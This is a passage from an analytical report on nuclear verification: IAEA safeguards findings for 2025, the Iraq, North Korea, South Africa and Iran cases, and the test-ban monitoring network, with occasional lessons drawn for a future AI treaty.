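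Inspectors also use containment and surveillance. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant moves behind thick walls with few exits, where cameras and radiation detectors can pick up unexpected movements. Anyone diverting plutonium would have to evade these as well as hide the loss in the accounts, which makes diversion considerably harder than the arithmetic alone suggests. But cameras cannot measure what is in a tank, and if they fail or a government switches them off, inspectors have to rely on the accounts.

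Large discrepancies can arise without any evidence of theft. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kg less plutonium than recorded, a gap that had built up over about 25 years. Officials later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities, after allowing for plutonium lost in waste and through radioactive decay.

### The findings for 2025

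In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities, as Yeni Şafak reported in *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. This averages about ten days per facility, but the agency spends far longer at a reprocessing plant than at a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium. Between 2015 and 2025 the amount of material under safeguards rose by about 25 per cent and the number of places to check by about 10 per cent, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the Safeguards Statement for 2025 by the Egyptian news site El Balad.

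The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The table compares these results with the agency's figures for 2024.

| What the IAEA concluded | States in 2024 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use (the broader conclusion) | 75 | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; the state has an Additional Protocol and evaluation continues | 61 | 63 |
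| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol | 31 | 32 |
| Iran: a conclusion for some declared material only | Not listed separately | 1 |
| Particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful use (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | 3 |
| Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed (five nuclear powers) | 5 | 5 |
| Total with a conclusion | 175 | 179 |
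| No conclusion, because of an old small quantities protocol | 15 | 11 |

The rise from 175 to 179 came from paperwork, as four countries (Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia) updated their small quantities protocols. A year earlier, the total had fallen sharply from the 189 states that Nuclear Engineering International reported for 2023, because the agency stopped drawing conclusions for states with the old protocol. It had become stricter about what counted as enough evidence, so the lower total arguably better reflected what the agency had evidence for.

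The number of states for which the IAEA draws the broader conclusion is a better measure of the system's reach, and it has hardly changed. It was 74 in 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), and 75 in 2025. For these states, the agency found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The agency bases this judgement on a wide search and has to make it again every year. The conclusion cannot prove that nothing is hidden or guarantee what a future government will do.

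The 63 states still under evaluation are not necessarily under suspicion. Morocco received its first broader conclusion for 2024, about 13 years after its Additional Protocol took effect. Ukraine did not receive one for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, and the European Union noted that the agency had found nothing there that suggested a proliferation concern. The agency has much weaker means of looking for secret work in the 32 states without an Additional Protocol, so a clean finding on their declared material leaves open the bigger question of whether they are doing such work.

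The conclusion for the five nuclear powers is weaker still. It covers only the facilities the agency selected, and it would remain true even if a government had withdrawn material from inspection, as its agreement allows. It provides no assurance about their weapons programmes, which these inspections were never meant to restrain.

Iran counts towards the 179 even though the agency could not account for its most worrying material. The IAEA found no sign of diversion at the declared sites that the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 did not hit. It could not draw a conclusion about material previously declared at several of the damaged sites. That material included a large amount of highly enriched uranium. Grossi put Iran's stock of this uranium at 440 kg.

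## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: inspection when a state conceals or refuses

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all accepted IAEA safeguards and later hid nuclear work from the inspectors or shut them out. Article XII.C of the agency's Statute requires the board to report such a state to the Security Council, where governments decide how to respond.

### Iraq, before and after 1991

Throughout the 1980s Iraq was an NPT member in apparently good standing. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors, and they found the fuel in place. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had declared no nuclear material in those buildings, so the inspectors did not go in. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started preparing to extract weapons-usable uranium from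 the inspected fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before anyone could stop it.

The Gulf War ended that work, and Iraq's defeat gave the IAEA powers it had never had in any country. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its whole programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Iraq still tried to hide evidence. In June, inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries driving off with equipment for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, Iraqi forces kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents on the weapons programme. Over the next few years the inspectors destroyed or removed the equipment and took the weapons-usable uranium out of the country. The earlier failure at Tuwaitha led to the Additional Protocol.

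Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. By then the US government was claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, citing purchases of aluminium tubes and an attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The inspectors found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets, and they established that the letters describing the Niger deal were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

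With enough access, the inspectors reached the right conclusion about Iraq when the world's best-funded intelligence services did not, but their findings had no effect on the decision to go to war.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement enter into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so they could use the proportion of americium in a sample to estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium. The results pointed to several rounds of separation in different years. North Korea therefore had more plutonium than it had declared, although the samples could not show how much more.

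American satellite photographs then revealed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste that might have settled the question. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its procedure for visiting places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

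Direct talks with the United States achieved more. Under a deal in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years but never resolved the 1992 discrepancy. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Council again that February. The Council imposed its first sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

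Detection had taken a few months, but the first sanctions came thirteen years later. North Korea let inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. By 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests. The sanctions have been less closely monitored since 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations. Inspection also cannot stop a state from leaving the NPT. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so a state can learn the technology as a member and leave when it is ready to build a bomb.

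### South Africa, which wanted to be believed

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk admitted to the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors found it hard to show that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium and had not kept back enough for a bomb. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much it should have produced. At first the figures did not match, partly because some uranium-235 had been left in the plant's waste. South Africa let the inspectors visit any site they asked for, including two shafts it had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

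By September 1993 the IAEA had reported finding no reason to think the declaration was incomplete. Reaching that conclusion took about two years, even though the country had good records and its government was eager to be believed.

### Iran from Natanz to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant near Arak. Keeping Natanz secret was not clearly a breach in itself. The rules Iran then followed required it to submit a new plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring notice as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors who followed up the revelation did find breaches, including nuclear material and experiments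 that Iran had concealed for about 18 years.

The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and voted 27 to 3 the following February to report it to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran, four of them imposing sanctions. Meanwhile Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In September 2009 American, British and French leaders disclosed another enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier, and dissidents and spies had again found a plant before the agency did.

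The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave inspectors far more access. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235 and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could monitor centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, which ordinary safeguards do not cover, and any dispute over access to a suspicious site had to be resolved within 24 days. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra monitoring at €10.4 million a year, of which donors paid €4.6 million.

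The deal also tied sanctions relief to the inspectors' findings. Under the resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Security Council would lift its sanctions once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. If a participant later complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. An AI treaty could borrow this way around the veto, the usual obstacle to enforcement.

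IAEA inspectors had no way to keep the United States in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the stricter rule on declaring new nuclear facilities, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

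Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had given no "technically credible answers" about where the material came from or where it was, Ynet reported. Western officials suspected a link to a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. The board asked for a full assessment, and the IAEA produced *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

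### The missing 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency calculated the rest from operating records. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), more than enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg per bomb.

The uranium would probably need further enrichment first, to around 90 per cent, but most of that work is already done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the heavier uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, fewer than one of those 140 remains, and reaching 90 per cent means removing most of what is left. A small number of centrifuges in an ordinary-looking building could complete the enrichment.

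No inspector has seen this stock since June 2025. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, and by December 2026 nearly eighteen months had passed. Some reports give longer gaps, but those refer to other restrictions on access. Iran had barred several experienced inspectors and closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency, but other inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants until the bombing. UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024), for example, gives the mistaken impression that Iran had locked the agency out in 2021.

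The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the strikes. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran had stored some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. The whole stock is small enough to move by lorry, and in February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance. When the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack.

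The IAEA has also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment facility, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding, and agreed to an immediate visit, but the agency cancelled the visit when the bombing started. In June 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about the places the agency can watch from above, but it does not show what may be happening elsewhere.

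### Inspectors return, and leave again

The IAEA pulled its inspectors out of Iran by the end of June 2025, for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, but inspectors were back at the Bushehr power plant by late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records ten inspections in October and November, at seven of the 13 declared facilities unaffected by the attacks.

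By then Britain, France and Germany had used the 2015 deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the six old resolutions applied again from 28 September. Iran called the step "null and void". On 20 November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand precise information from Iran about the uranium (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Russia had objected that Grossi's report did not request a resolution (*Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). Grossi had just welcomed Iran's cooperation at the undamaged sites, but he also told the board that checks on the enriched uranium were long overdue (IAEA, 2025). Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on the day of the vote.

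Iranian officials had already called the agreement void before the resolution, and they kept admitting inspectors after terminating it, so the resolution probably didn't wreck a promising start. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but none of the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Press accounts disagree about which nuclear sites the new attacks hit. La Nouvelle Tribune lists Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, but the IAEA's June report describes no new damage at Fordow or Isfahan. The IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Some of the confusion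 may come from definitions, since the heavy water plant holds no nuclear material and does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days in early June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement, and Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites. Tehran replied that these visits would happen only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5 Nashville's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The interim agreement soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The IAEA visited no declared facilities over the summer, then visited Bushehr again in September.

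### Iran's case and the Western reply

Iran argues that it opened its facilities to inspection and foreign governments bombed them anyway. In June 2026 its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, counted 17 waves of attacks on safeguarded sites over the two wars. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, said that the agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of Iranian nuclear material, and that Iran accounted for more than 72 per cent of the agency's inspection work in countries with comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol. He said both wars followed board resolutions that the attackers then used to justify the attacks.

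Iranian officials also fear that inspections would help the next attack. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested on 15 November that the request to visit the bombed sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. He ruled out access until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, added two weeks later that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

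In September 2026, Sonia Farrey gave the board a joint response from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026) accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away now. Farrey argued that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA takes the same view of the law, and in February Grossi told Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

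The Western governments have the better legal argument. The non-compliance finding also came before the bombing and concerned years of unanswered questions, which weakens the Iranian foreign ministry's claim, reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), that the attacks are the source of the problem. The absence of any reported diversion means much less now that nobody can check. Najafi was wrong to say that the agency had not expressed even simple concern. On the first day of the attacks, Grossi told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and he cited resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers, which he did not do.

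Iran's practical argument is much harder to dismiss. An honest inspection of a bombed plant would reveal what had survived and where it was. Two of the four governments demanding that information are the United States, which did some of the bombing, and Britain, its close ally. President Trump said on 4 December 2026 that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. No public evidence shows that inspectors passed targeting information to anyone, and Western and Israeli intelligence knew about the main sites long ago. But inspection relies on a state believing that it is safer declaring its uranium than hiding it, and Iran has less reason to believe that than it had in 2015.

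Grossi has sought progress in small steps. His November report encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return, according to an AFP account in Arab News. The report also repeated that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. Iran had told the agency that talks on resuming inspections were impossible in the current security situation, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to revive talks between Washington and Tehran after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

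### Back to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the non-compliance finding, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The four Western sponsors conceded that the Statute makes such a report mandatory, and the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists repeated postponements, each meant to give Iran time to cooperate. The Statute sets no deadline, so the board could delay the report for as long as a majority preferred diplomacy.

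Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, supported the 2006 referral but voted against this one, as did Niger. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The table compares this referral with the board's main earlier reports to the Council.

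| Country and year | What the IAEA reported | How the Security Council responded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret enrichment programme | Condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions and compulsory inspection |
| Romania, 1992 | Small plutonium experiment under the old dictatorship, disclosed by the new government | No action |
| North Korea, 1993 | Undeclared plutonium and a refused inspection | Called on it to comply |
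| North Korea, 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | No sanctions until the 2006 bomb test |
| Libya, 2004 | Secret weapons programme that Libya had just renounced | Welcomed the decision |
| Iran, 2006 | Long concealment of nuclear work | Six resolutions by 2010, four with sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Probable secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | No action |
| Iran, 2026 | Unexplained nuclear material at undeclared sites | Russia and China can veto new measures |

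The strength of the IAEA's evidence does little to explain these responses. The case against North Korea in 1993 was technically strong but brought no sanctions. The Security Council was toughest on Iraq in 1991 and on Iran after 2006, when no permanent member was willing to protect the accused state.

### The promise to disarm

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection as part of a bargain. In Article VI of the NPT, every member, including the five recognised nuclear powers, commits to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target, and it makes nobody responsible for checking compliance.

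The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s. Almost all of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, which cut their Cold War surpluses, partly under treaties they negotiated and inspected themselves. The NPT may have added some pressure, but the end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, six years after its on-site inspections stopped. China's arsenal is growing quickly. None of the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT has given up its weapons. South Africa, the only country to have built its own bombs and then scrapped them all, did so before it joined the NPT.

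NPT members hold a review conference roughly every five years. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons received promises in return for giving up the threat to let it lapse. The 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament and the 2010 conference on a 64-point action plan, but the nuclear powers have left most of the important commitments unfulfilled. The next two conferences could not agree on a final document. The 2015 meeting broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked a text that mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

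Members scheduled the next conference for New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, shortly after a ceasefire in the war with Iran. These conferences decide by consensus and cannot amend the treaty, so even a unanimous final document would not give Article VI a deadline or an inspector.

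## The nuclear test ban: a monitoring network without a treaty in force

In 1995, NPT members also called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of the following year, and this time they met the deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although governments have built most of the worldwide sensor network meant to detect violations.

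### Forty-four names

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia pressed for such a rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 with the list intact.

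By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), a factsheet from the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Tonga was the latest to ratify. But the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed; and Russia has revoked its ratification. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states whose ratifications stand. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and no president since has asked it to vote again, according to Rauf (2025), in *Is a Critical Pillar of the Global Nuclear Arms Control Architecture*.

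Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States. This raised the number of states whose ratification is still needed for entry into force from eight to nine, but had little immediate legal effect because the treaty was not in force. Russia is still a signatory and hosts monitoring stations. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and worked on replacing equipment at three Russian stations.

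The episode did show how easily a government can back out before a treaty takes effect. Russia needed only to pass a new law. Once the CTBT is in force, leaving it will take six months' notice, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026); the NPT requires three. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, now wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

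The NPT's requirements were much easier to meet. It needed 43 ratifications, but only three had to come from named states (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), and it entered into force within two years. China and France did not join until 1992. The test ban's rule protects the great powers from being bound while a rival is free, but it also lets any of the 44 named states block the treaty. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to name the United States and China. Naming dozens of other states as well would make the treaty much more likely to fail.

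### What the stations pick up

The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table shows how many of these the CTBTO had certified as meeting its technical standards by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of facility | What it does | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Records shock waves in the ground and sends data continuously | 50 | 45 |
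| Auxiliary seismic | Supplies extra ground data on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Records sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Records sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Collects radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratory | Analyses samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

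The network is 91 per cent complete by number of facilities, but progress on the rest is slow. The CTBTO certified only one more station in 2025, an infrasound station in China, and work had not begun on 13 others. Much of the effort now goes into replacing old equipment, and 62 such projects were under way or finished during the year. Gas detection is further behind, with 26 of 40 planned systems certified.

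The seismic, underwater and infrasound stations show when and where something released energy. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction while an earthquake makes it slide along a fault, and the two produce different wave patterns. These signals cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive material, especially xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with rock and can seep out of an underground test site. Nuclear reactors and factories making medical isotopes release xenon too, so analysts have to know the normal background level. They also run weather models backwards to work out where the gas came from.

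The host countries own and operate the stations. Satellite and internet links carry the measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna almost immediately. Software there identifies which signals from different stations came from the same event, and analysts check the results before issuing a bulletin. Signatories can get both the raw measurements and the analysis, and they receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours. The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), promises all members equal access to the data, whatever they pay. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps most of its measurements confidential.

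Equal access to data is of little use to a country with no one to analyze it. Since 2022, the CTBTO has helped 17 countries set up or revive national data centres. Under the treaty, member states, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, as CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* explains. This keeps the staff out of political disputes, but governments can interpret the same signal differently.

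### North Korea's six tests

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's only real trials. The magnitudes in the table come from the CTBTO. The yields, in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), are estimates by the seismologist Yao and colleagues, listed on core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 | Found in Canada two weeks later |
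| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Found in Japan and Russia, about 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | About 4.9 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | None confirmed |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 109 ± 49 | None confirmed |

The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, when only about 60 per cent of it was working. Twenty-two stations recorded the 2006 test, 61 the 2009 test and 96 the 2013 test, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test*. The numbers rose because the network had more stations and the 2013 explosion was larger. In 2013 member states had the data before North Korea announced the test, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. More than 100 facilities registered the 2017 test. The CTBTO first estimated its magnitude at 5.8 and then raised the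 estimate to 6.1, according to its *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

The size of an explosion is harder to establish than its location. The shaking also depends on the rock and the depth, so the estimate for North Korea's 2017 test ranges from about 60 to almost 160 kilotons. The sensors also reveal little about a bomb's design. North Korea said its January 2016 test was a hydrogen bomb. Many experts doubted this because the explosion was about the same size as the one in 2013, but they could not settle the question from the seismic record.

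The 2009 test left a more basic doubt about whether the explosion was nuclear at all. No station found any xenon, perhaps because North Korea had learned to seal its tunnels. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained over 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material. The report also allows that the event could have been a conventional explosion staged to look nuclear. This is very unlikely, because North Korea would have had to pack thousands of tonnes of explosives into a mountain unnoticed, but the sensors alone could not rule it out, though inspectors at the site might have.

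### What must wait for entry into force

Once the treaty is in force, any member can request an on-site inspection. A 51-member Executive Council will have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its members must vote in favour. If it approves, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, or up to 130 days with extensions. They would fly over the area, look for disturbed ground, listen for aftershocks and survey for buried cavities. They would also test gas from the soil for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so a late inspection can miss it.

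For now the CTBTO can only practise inspections. It has 140 stand-in inspectors on its roster and another 96 in training. Sri Lanka was going to host a full-scale exercise but withdrew in February 2025. Namibia agreed to host it in 2026. It would be the first since 2014.

The Executive Council does not exist yet either. It would hear complaints and could ask a suspected state to correct the problem by a deadline. If that failed, it could refer the case to a conference of all members, which could suspend the state's rights, and the dispute could end up at the UN. Today a government that sees a suspicious signal can make its accusation public or go to the Security Council, and it could do both without the treaty. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, which never signed the CTBT, rested on the UN Charter.

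The CTBT shows that governments can pay for and run technical verification before a treaty binds anyone. But even if data from every station indicated that a country had tested a bomb, the finding would have no legal consequence under the treaty. This matters for proposals such as *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which calls for an AI treaty body that would monitor remotely and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. The test ban has so far delivered only the remote monitoring.

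### Who pays for it

Countries that signed the treaty set up the CTBTO in November 1996 as a preparatory commission. Any country that signs becomes a member, so the United States and China can host stations, receive data and help govern the commission even though they have not ratified the treaty.

The commission's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, or $139.3 million at the one-to-one exchange rate it uses for budgeting. Members chose zero nominal growth for 2026, as they did at the IAEA. At the end of 2025 the commission had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, and about two-thirds of them worked on verification.

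By 31 December 2025, members had paid about 84 per cent of that year's assessed contributions, down from around 95 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. If contributions were meant to cover the whole budget, the shortfall was about $22 million at the commission's exchange rate. The commission had some extra money because members had agreed to give up $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus, most of it for maintaining stations.

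Host countries must themselves pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, and several poorer ones have struggled to do so. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operating in 2025. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping to keep such stations running.

It is unclear whether the CTBTO is one of the two agencies affected by the American funding limits that Stricker discussed in October 2026. The OPCW probably is. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The United States normally pays more than a fifth of the CTBTO's assessed contributions, so a similar cut would leave a large shortfall. The drop in payments in 2025 came before these reports and is not evidence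 of such a cut.

### Accusations too small to check

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were doing it. The next day 172 countries backed an annual UN resolution supporting the CTBT, and the United States cast the only vote against it. On 10 November the American representative Howard Solomon told CTBTO members that the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with other nuclear-armed states, according to The Independent's *US official defends Trump's nuclear test comments*. He said that Russia and China had not kept to a standard of zero nuclear yield, which both countries deny.

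The dispute concerns explosions that may be too small for the network to detect. Experts told the Associated Press that it cannot detect very low-yield tests inside underground metal chambers. Floyd says it can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the size of North Korea's first test, and anything larger. Solomon did not say whether he was accusing Russia and China of tests below that size.

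In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, made the more specific charge that China had set off an underground nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away. If the two magnitudes are comparable, the ground motion was about 22 times weaker than in North Korea's 2006 test. Yeaw said that the signal looked like a single explosion and didn't fit an earthquake or mining, and that China had muffled the blast by detonating the device in a large cavity.

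Floyd said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the network's threshold, and that the data could not show what caused them. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for American testing. Both governments can see the station's raw data but still disagree. Yeaw may have undisclosed intelligence, but the public evidence does not establish that China tested a bomb. Inspectors arriving in the summer of 2020 could have looked for argon-37, but any that was there has long since decayed.

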